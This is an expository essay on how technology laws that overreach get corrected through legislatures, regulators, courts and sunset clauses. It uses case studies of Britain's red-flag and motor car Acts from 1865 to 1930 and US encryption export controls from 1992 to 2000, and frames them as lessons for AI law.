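# How technology statutes are corrected after overreach, and what AI law can learn

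## How technology laws are corrected, and how to time it

Legislatures often regulate a new technology before anyone knows how people will use it, and some of the laws they pass go too far. A law overreaches when it covers more conduct, devices or people than its purpose requires, or when its penalties are out of proportion to the harm. A correction is a later change that removes or reduces the excess.

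Overreach takes three forms. First, a law's scope can be too wide. Section 66A of India's Information Technology Act made it a crime to send online messages that caused "annoyance" or "inconvenience", with up to three years in prison, and Human Rights Watch (2016) found that police mostly used it to arrest peaceful critics. Second, a law can cover the right conduct but set penalties that are too harsh. The American Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans almost all automated calls ("robocalls") to mobile phones, and private parties can sue for up to $1,500 per violation. The penalty for 100,000 unlawful calls can therefore reach $150 million, regardless of how much harm they did. Third, a rule that made sense when it passed can become outdated as technology changes, as when a speed limit written for heavy steam engines still applies to light petrol cars thirty years later.

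People rarely agree that a given law overreached. A Senate sponsor of the robocall ban called robocalls "the scourge of modern civilization", and the federal government received 3.7 million complaints about them in 2019. Political groups that wanted to reach voters by robocall saw the ban as a restriction on speech. In their 2020 US Supreme Court case, *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants*, Justice Neil Gorsuch thought the ban itself was unconstitutional, while Justice Brett Kavanaugh saw no constitutional problem with a ban that applied to everyone.

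### Five routes to a correction

A legislature can amend or repeal a law. A regulator can change the detailed rules under the law if the legislature gave it that power. A court can rule against the law, and a law with an expiry date can lapse.

Three of these routes have altered the robocall ban. In 2015 Congress amended it to allow calls that collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the government. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, has used its delegated power to exempt package-delivery notices and certain healthcare calls. A court ruling also changed the ban in the 2020 case. Expiry ended a different law. In 1994 Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed when proposals to make it permanent failed.

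The routes differ most in who can start them. Any legislator can propose an amendment or a repeal, but in the United States it must then pass both houses and go to the president. An agency can act without a new vote, though only within its powers. A court can act only after someone affected by the law sues. A law with an expiry date lapses without anyone having to start the process.

These differences matter because it is almost certainly easier to block a repeal than to pass a new law, as Gersen (2007) argues in *Temporary Legislation*. Elbridge Gerry raised a version of this worry in the first US Congress, warning that without an expiry date, the president or a single house could keep a law in force against the wishes of everyone else. A lawsuit avoids that obstacle because a plaintiff with a good case doesn't need a legislative majority.

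### What a court can do to a law

The quickest judicial remedy is an injunction, which in this context is a court order forbidding officials to enforce a statute. A preliminary injunction applies while the case is running, so it can stop a law before the law affects anyone. It is also provisional, and judges disagree about when to grant it. Florida and Texas both passed laws limiting how large online platforms may remove or demote users' posts, and NetChoice, a trade group, challenged both before they took effect. One federal appeals court upheld an injunction against the main provisions of Florida's law, while another refused to block the Texas law. In 2024, the Supreme Court set aside both judgments and sent the cases back without finally deciding whether either law was constitutional (Congressional Research Service, *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, 2024).

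An injunction may also protect only the firm that wins it, leaving its competitors bound by the law. In *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts generally may not issue injunctions broader than the parties need for complete relief. The Court did not rule on class actions or on orders that set aside an agency's rule, so those wider remedies remain available. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) tracked 34 nationwide injunctions that courts had issued against the second Trump administration before the decision. A year later, 14 remained in effect, and courts had issued such injunctions in 16 further cases.

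To have a statute struck down for everyone, a challenger usually has to attack it "on its face", which ordinarily means showing that no set of circumstances exists in which the law would be valid. American free speech law has an easier test, called overbreadth. A court may strike down a law if a substantial number of its applications are unconstitutional, judged against its plainly legitimate ones. The First Amendment Encyclopedia gives the example of *Thornhill v. Alabama* (1940), in which the Court struck down a total ban on labour picketing because it outlawed peaceful discussion along with violence. The test is easier because people who fear prosecution keep quiet and so never have a case of their own to bring. Overbreadth is much narrower than overreach, since a law such as a licensing rule for engines may overreach badly without restricting protected speech.

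Even under the gentler test, facial challenges are "hard to win", as the US Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice*. The parties in that case had argued mostly about Facebook's News Feed. But the two state laws seemed to cover much more, possibly including direct messages, online marketplaces and payment services, and the Court could not weigh the unconstitutional applications against the constitutional ones without knowing about those too. A broad law can therefore take longer to correct in court than a narrow one, because the challenger has to analyze more applications.

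A court that finds a fault in a statute must then decide how much of the statute to strike down. Severability is the practice of striking one part and keeping the rest. Judges first look for a severability clause, which states that the rest should survive. If there is none, they presume that it should, provided that what remains can work as a law on its own. In the robocall case, the plaintiffs argued that the 2015 exception for government debt favoured one kind of speech over another, and they asked the Court to strike down the whole ban. Six justices agreed that the exception was unconstitutional, but seven chose to remove it and keep the ban. The plaintiffs still could not make their calls, and collectors of government debt lost the right to make theirs. Gorsuch objected that "not a single person will be allowed to speak more freely". Kavanaugh answered that the constitutional injury was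 unequal treatment, and that equal treatment cured it. Under the definition of correction given above, the ruling repaired a constitutional fault but did not correct overreach, because it widened the ban.

Kavanaugh called the Court's approach to severability stable and predictable. The legal scholar William Baude disagrees in *Severability First Principles* (2023). He reviewed a decade of rulings, including this one, and found that the analysis had been inconsistent and that the justices could not agree. A legislature that relies on a severability clause therefore has good odds, but no guarantee, of keeping the rest of its law.

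### Clauses that plan for error

Legislators can also prepare for mistakes when they write the law. They have several devices for this, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens if nobody acts.

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires a report or a fresh decision at a set time, while the law stays in force. Since 1998, for example, the FCC has had to review its rules for telecommunications providers in every even-numbered year and decide whether competition has made any of them unnecessary, but the rules stay in force if it does nothing.

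A provision for expedited judicial review lets challenges to a law reach the highest court faster. Under the Children's Internet Protection Act, for example, a panel of three trial judges hears any challenge to the law on its face, and its decision can be appealed directly to the Supreme Court. The law still stands if nobody sues, and challengers must pass the same legal tests as they would without the provision. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator waives or relaxes some rules for chosen firms, which operate under supervision for a limited time. If nobody acts on the results, the firms return to the ordinary rules when the trial ends, and the general law stays the same.

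A sunset clause is the only one of these devices that corrects a law when the legislature does nothing. Gersen describes it as shifting who bears the burden of legislating. Critics can end an expiring law by blocking its renewal, instead of having to get a repeal through every stage at which someone can block it.

The expiry date also changes what the law is worth to its supporters. Suppose it brings them a benefit *v* each year, and they value each year at a fraction δ of the year before. A permanent law is then worth *v*/(1 − δ) to them. If δ is 0.9, that is ten times *v*, while a five-year law with no prospect of renewal is worth about 4.1 times *v*. Gersen infers that interest groups should pay less for temporary laws, but he also thinks such laws are almost certainly easier to pass. That could add to overreach, since legislators may pass a doubtful law because it will expire.

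A sunset clause can postpone a correction. Few people will spend political effort on repealing a law in its second year if it will lapse in its third. Congress did repeal the Bankruptcy Act of 1800 after three years of its five-year term, but Gersen thinks such early repeals are relatively rare. If the sunset is perhaps ten years away, he expects interest groups to treat the law as permanent until the date comes near. So the length of the term matters as well as the clause itself, though it is hard to prove in any one case that a clause caused the correction that followed.

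### Two ways to time a correction

The time a law takes to be corrected can be measured from its enactment (the age at correction) or from the first authoritative finding of a problem (the delay after notice). The two can be very different. Suppose that in 1990 a legislature requires a pilot's licence for every unmanned aircraft, when only the army and a few surveyors fly them, and nobody objects. Toy drones go on sale in 2014, an official inquiry reports in 2015 that the law is turning children into offenders, and the legislature exempts toys in 2016. The age at correction is 26 years, and the delay after notice is one year.

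Judged only by the law's age at correction, that legislature looks negligent, even though for most of that time the law did no harm that anyone could have corrected. The delay between notice and correction has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out any years in which a law did harm before anyone in authority looked into it. The delay also depends on what counts as notice, which here means a court judgment, an official inquiry or a regulator's own finding. Industry complaints don't count, because regulated industries tend to complain from the first day and some of them are wrong. Both measures apply only to laws that were eventually corrected.

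They also stop at the legal change, and practice may lag well behind it. India's Supreme Court struck down section 66A on March 24, 2015. Police made an arrest under it months later, and one officer, quoted by Human Rights Watch, explained that "we came to know later" about the ruling. FactChecker's *All You Need to Know About the Struck Down Section 66A* reports that police registered 1,307 further cases under the section in the six years after the ruling. That count is a litigant's figure, taken from a petition by the People's Union for Civil Liberties, a rights group. But the court noted in October 2022 that the provision was still in use, and it forbade further prosecutions, according to ThePrint's *Don’t try anyone under invalid Sec 66A of IT Act*. The Supreme Court of India (2022) also ordered any publication that quotes section 66A to tell readers that it is unconstitutional.

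That last order deals with a general weakness of court rulings. When judges invalidate a provision, its words stay on the statute book until the legislature repeals them. Kavanaugh pointed out in the robocall case that this is also true in the United States. An officer who looks up the offence may find it in print with nothing to show that it is void.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known account of why timing is so hard. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms well enough to know what to change, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built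 and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time the harms were plain, so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning those whose mistakes people can discover quickly and cheaply, and whose harms are small and quick to remove. He had technologies in mind, but the test also applies to statutes, and the two measures, age at correction and delay after notice, fit it fairly well. The delay is the time it took to remove the mistake. Subtracting it from the age at correction leaves roughly the time it took to discover the mistake, plus any years before the law became one.

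Croy objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and that early on, when Collingridge most wants people to spend it, nobody can say how much is worth spending. If prediction were impossible, there would be no reason to prefer the easily corrected path to any other, but Croy thinks prediction comes in degrees. A law that expires every three years raises the same problem. It uses up legislative time and leaves firms unsure of the rules, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely the first version is to be wrong.

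Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work, including several other strategies such as keeping a range of technical options open. The record since 1980 also counts against the idea that the dilemma always holds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks well, often because a new machine caused harm in a familiar way, such as through a known pollutant. In those cases, regulation lagged behind and then caught up. The article finds control harder where the mechanism of harm is new, where the risk depends heavily on how people respond to the technology, or where the capability is diffuse and hard to define.

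## Britain's motor vehicle laws, 1865 to 1930

Motor cars came to Britain under a law that Parliament had written for traction engines, the steam-powered machines that ploughed fields and hauled heavy wagons. Some were 9 feet wide and weighed 14 tons, and contractors drove them from farm to farm. The Locomotive Act 1861 set speed limits of 10 mph in the country and 5 mph in towns. The Locomotives Act 1865 cut those limits to 4 mph and 2 mph, with a fine of up to £10 for speeding. It also required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards in front with a red flag, warn riders that the engine was coming, and help horses past it. The Act also banned the crew from sounding the whistle.

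The rules had an obvious purpose, because horses pulled almost everything else on the road and a frightened horse could kill people. At least one member of Parliament thought the bill too lenient. According to Hansard, the published record of parliamentary debates, a Mr Greenwood tried to block it at its last stage in the Commons because many roads were very narrow and could not stand the wear. Critics have since claimed that railway and horse-carriage interests were behind the restrictions, but others dispute this. There is also some evidence that light steam carriages, which had wide tyres and no hooves, wore the road less than horse traffic did, but this is weak evidence about a 14-ton engine.

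### The red flag and the light car

The 1865 Act, the best-known example of overreach in technology law, had an expiry date, but Parliament kept postponing it. According to Hansard, a member asked in July 1867 whether the government would continue several Acts due to expire before the end of the year, including the "Locomotives on Roads Act", which was almost certainly the 1865 Act. The Chancellor of the Exchequer referred him to an Expiring Laws Bill due that night. Parliament was still renewing the 1865 Act a year at a time in 1902.

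In 1878 Parliament replaced the flag rule in England with a requirement that someone walk at least 20 yards ahead of the engine and help horses when necessary. It kept the 1865 speed limits, and it let county authorities ban engines from the roads at certain hours and charge an annual licence fee of up to £10. Some counties exceeded these powers and passed byelaws that kept the flag, much as Indian police kept using section 66A after the Supreme Court had struck it down. West Sussex required a second man with a flag behind the engine. The 1878 change did not apply to Ireland. In 1902 an Irish member told the Commons that a man with a red flag still walked in front of every steamroller there. Parliament therefore took 13 years to correct the flag rule in England and at least 37 to correct it in Ireland.

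The main correction for motor cars came on August 14, 1896, with the UK Parliament's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896*. It exempted vehicles from the earlier locomotive laws if they weighed under three tons unladen, gave off no visible smoke or vapour, and pulled no more than one other vehicle. The law now treated them as carriages. They needed a bell, and a lamp at night, but no walking attendant, and they could go at up to 14 mph. The Local Government Board, the department responsible, could lower that limit by regulation, but only Parliament could raise it.

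Measured from 1865, the age at correction is 31 years, but for most of that time there were hardly any cars for the law to hold back. Karl Benz patented his petrol car in Germany in 1886, and the British campaign for a new law took place mostly in 1895 and 1896. Harry Lawson, a Coventry manufacturer, bought the British rights to Daimler's engine patents in 1895, and *The Autocar* magazine began publishing that November. Sir David Salomons, founder of the Self-Propelled Traffic Association, spent many hours advising officials on what the law should say. Measured from the start of that campaign, the delay was about a year. Industry lobbying isn't authoritative notice, so the campaign's start is only a rough guide to when the law began to do harm.

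A year may also be too short. Inventors had run steam carriages on British roads in the 1830s, and a few people were still building private ones around 1860. Few buyers would want a carriage that had to follow a man on foot. The 1865 Act may have discouraged people from building light vehicles, and there is no way to count how many they would otherwise have built.

The 1896 Act left the old rules in place for heavy engines. By 1916 the law on them was spread over four Acts, and Commercial Motor, a trade magazine, warned readers that they would constantly have to work out whether a given section was still in force.

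### A three-year law that lasted 27 years

The *Motor Car Act 1903* raised the speed limit for cars to 20 mph and introduced registration numbers and driving licences, which cost five shillings and required no test. Its first section made it an offence to drive recklessly, or at a speed dangerous to the public given the road and the traffic on it. The Act came into force on January 1, 1904 and was to expire at the end of 1906.

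People disagreed from the start about whether the 20 mph limit overreached. The House of Lords had passed the bill without a fixed limit, and the Commons added one. Driving at a dangerous speed was already an offence, so the fixed limit extended the law only to drivers who exceeded 20 mph without endangering anyone. But it is much easier to prove in court that a driver exceeded a fixed speed than that the speed was dangerous. Motorists were also divided. When John Douglas-Scott-Montagu, who chaired the Automobile Club's working group on the bill, accepted a limit, the club's chairman called him a traitor.

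A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, began work on motor cars in September 1905 under Lord Selby. The timing should have suited a sunset clause, because the experts would report before the law expired. On March 13, 1906, Montagu, by then Lord Montagu of Beaulieu, asked the government in the Lords what it planned to do. In his speech (Hansard, 1906), he said that Parliament had passed the 1903 Act "somewhat in a hurry" and that another hasty law would be worse than waiting. He suggested including the Act in that year's Expiring Laws Continuance Bill, an annual bill that renewed many temporary laws together, to give everyone time to study the commission's report. He also asked for an interim report on bad driving and dust, which he thought too urgent to leave for a year.

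Earl Russell agreed about haste but wanted the Act to end sooner. He called the speed limit a blot on the Act. He said most of the country applied the limit sensibly, but certain counties enforced it without regard for its purpose. He also said many of the Act's penalties were far heavier than those in other Acts for similar offences. He would be "very sorry indeed to see the present Act continued indefinitely". Earl Carrington replied for the government that the report would almost certainly come too late for a new law that year. The Act would continue for twelve months, and he hoped to have a bill ready within that time.

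The government decided to renew the Act before it knew what the inquiry would find. Hansard (1906) records that on July 10 the government told the Lords that the commission had held 40 sittings, heard 120 witnesses and would probably report within a fortnight, and confirmed the renewal in the same answer. The renewal is still hard to fault, because the Act's critics had themselves asked for more time or accepted that they would have to wait, and the government promised to renew it for only one year.

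The commission reported on July 23, 1906. A majority wanted to abolish the 20 mph limit for light cars, and the commission objected to rural speed traps that raised money without protecting anyone. But its main recommendations, which Cunnane lists in *Royal conclusions*, also included a new limit of 12 mph in towns and villages, at dangerous corners and on steep hills. In villages, that would have been stricter than the existing law.

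Parliament did not act on the speed recommendations. Cunnane attributes the initial neglect to the new Liberal government's preoccupation with old age pensions and other welfare measures. But the proposal to raise revenue by making motorists pay for the roads became law after three years. In 1909 the Chancellor, David Lloyd George, introduced a petrol tax of threepence a gallon and a licence duty that rose from two guineas for the least powerful cars to 40 guineas for those over 60 horsepower.

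Parliament kept renewing the Act each year. John Burns, president of the Local Government Board, told the Commons that he could not promise a new motor law that session and would put the Act into the continuance bill for another year, according to Hansard's *Motor Car Legislation*. Arthur Stanley, a member of Parliament who had invested in a road haulage firm, presented bills to amend the Act in 1913 and 1914, but neither became law. The speed limit remained in force until the Road Traffic Act 1930, 27 years after Parliament set it and 24 years after the commission's report gave notice of the problem.

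### Renewing laws in bulk

A law with a sunset clause expires unless its supporters win a fresh vote, and the continuance bill made that vote very easy to win. Hansard's *Expiring Laws Continuance Bill*, a Commons debate of October 1902, shows how the procedure worked for the 1865 Act. Parliament added the Motor Car Act to the continuance bill in 1906.

Members could not use the bill to amend the Acts it renewed, as the Attorney General, Sir Robert Finlay, told them, and the chair ruled out an attempt to make some of the Acts permanent. A member could only move to strike an Act from the list, which would let the whole Act lapse. Letting the Motor Car Act lapse would have ended number plates, driving licences and the offence of reckless driving along with the speed limit. It would probably also have brought back the 14 mph limit of 1896, which the 1903 Act had replaced. Motorists who hated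 the 20 mph limit and people who feared cars therefore both had little reason to block renewal.

The bill also combined unrelated laws. In 1902 it covered the expenses of returning officers at elections, small promissory notes, the protection of sand grouse and the Ballot Act, which had introduced secret voting 30 years before. Nearly everyone who spoke thought it absurd to renew the Ballot Act every year. Finlay agreed in principle but said sorting permanent laws from temporary ones could take several weeks of parliamentary time, and he promised nothing. A government that wanted to keep any of these laws had to pass the bill, which renewed all the others too.

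Sir Albert Rollit used the 1865 Act as his example of what was wrong, because Parliament was about to renew for one year a penal law that four permanent Acts had since amended. He confessed that he did not understand them all himself. An Irish member, Mr O'Shee, then moved to drop the Act from the list of laws to be renewed. He complained that steamrollers needed a red flag while motor cars, which he thought far more dangerous, did not, and he wanted a flag in front of every car. Another member suggested that a steamroller should precede every car and a man with a flag every steamroller. O'Shee withdrew his motion, and the bill came out of committee two weeks later without amendment (Hansard, 1902).

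Members of Parliament rarely paid attention to any one temporary law, even though they could look up what was about to expire in a Register of Temporary Laws, kept following an 1866 select committee. An index of Hansard debates lists only four debates on expiring laws in which the 1865 Act came up, in 1897, 1902, 1912 and 1922. The index is probably incomplete, since it omits the 1867 question, but it shows no renewal fight like those that American surveillance powers later provoked.

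T. P. O'Connor, another Irish member, made the best case for annual renewal in the 1902 debate. Parliament had accepted some laws only on condition that they last only a few years, "in order to see how they worked", and he did not want a summary procedure to turn those experiments into permanent law. Renewal in bulk kept the laws formally temporary but did not make anyone examine how they had worked.

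Bundling was probably not the only cause of the delay. The Irish Free State inherited both the British motor laws and the habit of renewing them together. The Irish Statute Book's *Expiring Laws Continuance Act, 1922* (1922) renewed the 1865 Act in a list that began with a textile law of 1840. In 1924 a bill proposed to make several of these laws permanent, including the Motor Car Act, and the mover of an amendment asked to continue that Act "for one year, and one year only", according to the record of the Oireachtas (1924), the Irish parliament. Legislators had now considered the Act separately, but they still renewed it every year until 1932 and replaced it only in 1933, three years after Britain did. Someone also had to write the replacement and find time to pass it, and the expiry date did not force legislators to do so because they could extend it so easily.

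### No speed limit, then a new one

The Road Traffic Act 1930, which the transport minister Herbert Morrison introduced, repealed the Acts of 1865, 1896 and 1903 and abolished speed limits for cars. But it still regulated driving. Grace's Guide's *1930 Road Traffic Act* lists compulsory third-party insurance, fitness requirements for drivers, the Highway Code, a 30 mph limit for buses and coaches, and offences of dangerous and careless driving. Parliament had come to accept the Lords' 1903 view that the law should punish dangerous driving instead of a particular speed.

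Parliament restored a speed limit for cars in towns within four years. Road deaths had reached a record 7,305 in 1930, and in 1934 they reached 7,343, with 231,603 people injured. The Road Traffic Act 1934, introduced by transport minister Leslie Hore-Belisha, set a 30 mph limit in built-up areas. It also provided for pedestrian crossings and a compulsory test for new drivers, which began in June 1935. The Pedestrians' Association, founded in 1929, had campaigned for pedestrians, while the Automobile Association and the Royal Automobile Club resisted further legislation.

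These figures don't prove that abolishing the speed limit killed people. The old 20 mph limit stayed in force until January 1, 1931, so it still applied during the record number of deaths in 1930. Annual deaths rose by 38 between 1930 and 1934, or about half of one per cent. If traffic grew by more than that, as it almost certainly did, deaths fell relative to traffic. Insurance and the new driving offences arrived at the same time as abolition, so the figures cannot separate their effects. If drivers had already been ignoring the old limit, abolishing it may have changed their speeds very little. The figures don't show that abolition was safe either, because deaths might have fallen further if Parliament had kept a limit that drivers respected.

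They are more useful for showing where people were dying. About half of those killed were pedestrians, and three-quarters of those pedestrians, roughly 2,750 a year, died in built-up areas. That supported a speed limit in towns whether or not abolition had made the roads more dangerous, but it gave no reason to bring back the 20 mph limit on empty country roads. The 1934 Act left cars with a limit in towns and none outside them. The Royal Commission had recommended nearly the same in 1906, but with a town limit of 12 mph.

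## United States export controls on encryption, 1992 to 2000

For most of the 1990s, the federal government restricted the strength of the encryption that American software companies could sell abroad. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The government lifted most of the restriction in January 2000 without a new law from Congress, because officials could change the limit by regulation. Raising the speed limit for British motorists, by contrast, had required a new Act of Parliament.

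### Software on the munitions list

The Arms Export Control Act lets the government license weapons exports. Under the Act, the State Department kept the US Munitions List of goods it considered "inherently military in character", whatever the buyer meant to do with them. The list included nearly all equipment and software that could keep information secret.

This was reasonable while soldiers, diplomats and spies were the main users of encryption, as they were until the 1970s, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). In 1977 the government issued the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a published method with a 56-bit key, and businesses widely adopted it. By 1986 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had certified more than 400 products that used DES. Like the speed limit for traction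 engines, the munitions rule now covered products its drafters had not had in mind.

Companies much preferred the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses, to the State Department's list. The Commerce Department had to decide on a licence within 120 days, consider whether foreign firms already sold an equivalent product, and review its list periodically. A company could challenge a refusal before a judge. The State Department had no deadline and did not have to consider foreign products or review its list. It could refuse a licence for classified reasons, and the company could not appeal to anyone independent.

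From 1983 the State Department gradually loosened its rules, for example by letting banking products use keys of any length. In 1992 the government reached an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, on mass-market software. A product could move to the Commerce list if it used one of two encryption algorithms, RC2 or RC4, with a 40-bit key. The State Department published the detailed conditions in its newsletter, so it could change them without public comment. The National Research Council looked for an analytical reason for choosing 40 bits but found none, and thought the figure was most likely a political compromise.

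### What 40 bits meant

An *n*-bit key is a string of *n* ones and zeros, so there are 2ⁿ possible keys. An attacker with a scrambled message can try them all, which is called a brute-force search. Each extra bit doubles the work. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys and about 72 quadrillion 56-bit keys, or 65,536 times as many.

In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. The following January a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology matched that time with one $83,000 graphics computer, which tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed, trying every 56-bit key would have taken about 2,750 years.

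Custom hardware made DES much faster to break. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, spent less than a year and under $250,000 building a machine to do it. In July 1998 the machine found the key to a contest message after 56 hours. A network of tens of thousands of computers had set the previous record of 39 days. EFF put the machine's speed at more than 88 billion keys a second, while Rambus, a chip company, puts it at more than 92 billion when the machine found the key.

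At 90 billion keys a second, the machine could try every 40-bit key in 2⁴⁰ ÷ (9 × 10¹⁰), or about 12 seconds. Trying every 56-bit key would take about 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days. An attacker finds the key halfway through on average, which agrees with the 4.5-day average for DES in Dr. Dobb's Journal's *The Current State of DES* (1998). EFF was fairly lucky to find its key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the keys. The machine cost roughly three times as much as the student's computer and ran about 100,000 times as fast, because its chips only tested keys. In January 1999 the same machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers broke another DES message in 22 hours and 15 minutes, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*. Trying every 128-bit key would have taken the 1998 machine more than a hundred billion billion years.

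American law did not limit the encryption that people could use inside the country, but the export limit still affected them. Netscape sold a boxed version of its web browser in the United States with keys of up to 128 bits. It limited the downloadable version to 40 bits because foreigners could get it, and far more Americans used that version because it was easier to obtain. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module that American customers could replace, though many probably didn't. Writing two versions of a program cost little, but marketing and supporting both cost much more. The National Research Council concluded that the controls had weakened many products sold in the United States. This is the clearest evidence of overreach, because a rule meant to keep strong encryption from foreign adversaries also kept it from Americans.

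The rule could also leave American firms exposed abroad. Intruders copied papers and computer files from a multinational company's customer support office in China. Encryption would have limited the damage, but it was hard to get permission to use it there because a Chinese company owned the site.

Even a correction that nobody opposed took two years. Americans needed a temporary export licence to take encryption software abroad for their own use. In February 1994 the government promised to end this requirement, but it did not do so until February 1996. Senior officials agreed with critics that this was far too long for such a simple rule.

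### Foreign intelligence and ordinary traffic

The government's main argument was about foreign intelligence. A State Department official told the courts that wider encryption would help military targets, terrorists and drug smugglers hide their communications from the United States. In a November memorandum, the White House (1996) added that international criminal organizations could use encryption in ways that endangered Americans.

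Critics answered that serious adversaries already had strong encryption, and the National Research Council agreed that major powers made their own. But intelligence agencies also collect large volumes of unencrypted messages and pick out the interesting ones, which would be far harder if most of the traffic were encrypted, even weakly. The controls could therefore be useful without stopping a determined enemy, but only if they kept encryption from becoming a standard feature of ordinary software, and that was bound to burden ordinary users.

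The controls probably did slow the spread of encryption for a while. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose products. The Council, which gave 13 of its 16 committee members access to classified material, found that the controls had slowed the spread but could not say by how much. Americans rarely used encryption either, so indifference to security may explain some of the low use abroad.

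### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone device that encrypted calls with DES, and officials worried that a mass market for such devices would defeat lawful wiretaps. On April 16, 1993, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced a voluntary programme to improve telephone privacy while meeting "the legitimate needs of law enforcement".

The programme centred on the Clipper chip, which encrypted calls using Skipjack, a classified NSA method. Under an arrangement called key escrow, the government could recover each chip's key, which let investigators with legal authority listen to the calls. In February 1994 the White House (1994) named two agencies to store the keys, one in the Commerce Department and the other in the Treasury.

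Nearly everyone who sent written comments opposed the standard, but the government adopted it anyway. The standard was voluntary, so its success depended on buyers choosing it, and it had obvious disadvantages. Its encryption method was classified, so outside experts could not inspect it for flaws. It also needed special hardware, because a skilled opponent could work out the method from a software version. AT&T put the chip in its telephone device, but few people wanted it, and Clipper never became a common way to encrypt calls. The administration was already promising, on the day it approved the standard, to work with industry on other escrow products that might suit customers better.

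The administration then tried to use the export limit to promote key escrow. In August 1995 it proposed to let companies export software with 64-bit keys if they put the keys in escrow. In July 1996 Vice President Al Gore said that looser controls depended on industry accepting escrow, according to American Banker's *Banks May Benefit from Call for Stronger Encryption*. Companies that wanted to sell stronger products abroad now had to help with a wiretapping policy they had little reason to support.

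### The inquiry of 1996

The National Research Council's report was the first authoritative finding that the controls went too far. Congress sponsored the report, which the Council released on May 30, 1996 (Washington Technology, *NRC Recommendations Could Enhance Security*, 1996). The Council advised the government to relax the controls progressively without abolishing them. It recommended that companies be able to export 56-bit DES easily and that officials raise that threshold from time to time. It also recommended that approved foreign companies be able to buy stronger products if they agreed to hand over decrypted information on a lawful request.

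The National Research Council expected DES to be good enough for most purposes for another decade, because only very well-funded organizations could sustain brute-force attacks on it. EFF broke DES a little over two years later. The Council had based its estimate partly on computers doubling in speed every 18 months, but EFF's custom chips brought a much larger increase. The Council's advice to keep raising the threshold was sounder than its forecast, because even at the ordinary pace of improvement, a key has to grow by one bit every 18 months to stay equally hard to break.

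### A new department and a new rule

On November 15, 1996, President Clinton's *Executive Order 13026* and a memorandum issued the same day moved civilian encryption from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) put the change into effect at the end of December. Companies could export 56-bit products until January 1, 1999, if they committed to developing products with recoverable keys. Because the sunset clause applied to the relaxation rather than the restriction, the tighter rule would return if officials did nothing.

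The move to the Commerce Department also gave companies fewer safeguards than they might have expected. The department normally exempted software that foreign companies already offered, but this exemption didn't cover encryption. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline, and courts could not review the final decision.

Members of Congress introduced bills, including the Security and Freedom through Encryption Act, to relax export controls on encryption, but none became law. Clinton's memorandum may have made passing such a bill harder, because it provided that encryption should go back on the Munitions List, where the law allowed, if a new export statute did not permit adequate controls.

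### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him that the program was a munition and that he needed a licence to "export" it, a paper about it and a set of written instructions. Bernstein sued on February 21, 1995. The dates that follow are from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, counts as speech. In December she held that the State Department's licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The government had just moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein had to amend his case to challenge the new rules too. Patel ruled against those rules on August 25, 1997, and issued an injunction,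 but two weeks later she suspended it while the government appealed.

On May 6, 1999, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the district judge's ruling by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). It treated the scheme as a prior restraint, a rule that forces people to get official permission before they speak. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy interests, which the court thought hardly limited their discretion. A person may challenge a licensing scheme for speech on its face if it gives officials unlimited discretion, without the court first weighing its lawful applications against its unlawful ones. Bernstein therefore avoided the problem that later held up the challenges to the Florida and Texas platform laws.

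The court withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favor on September 30, 1999, less than five months after issuing it, and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government then changed the rules again, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back without deciding it. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but in July 2003 Patel held that he no longer had standing, meaning the right to sue.

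Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. He sued in August 1996 and lost in July 1998, according to the ACLU's *In Legal First, Federal Appeals Court is Unanimous*. The Commerce Department said that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code, but that he might need a licence to export the same chapter in electronic form. On April 4, 2000, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but that national security can outweigh that protection. It left the trial judge to consider the new rules. Neither appeal court issued a final judgment that forced the government to stop licensing encryption.

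### The rule of January 2000

The White House announced a new policy on September 16, 1999, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) brought it into force on January 14. Companies could export encryption of any key length to foreign businesses and individuals, usually after a single technical review. They could also sell widely available "retail" products to foreign governments. Programmers could post freely available source code online without a review if they told the bureau where it was.

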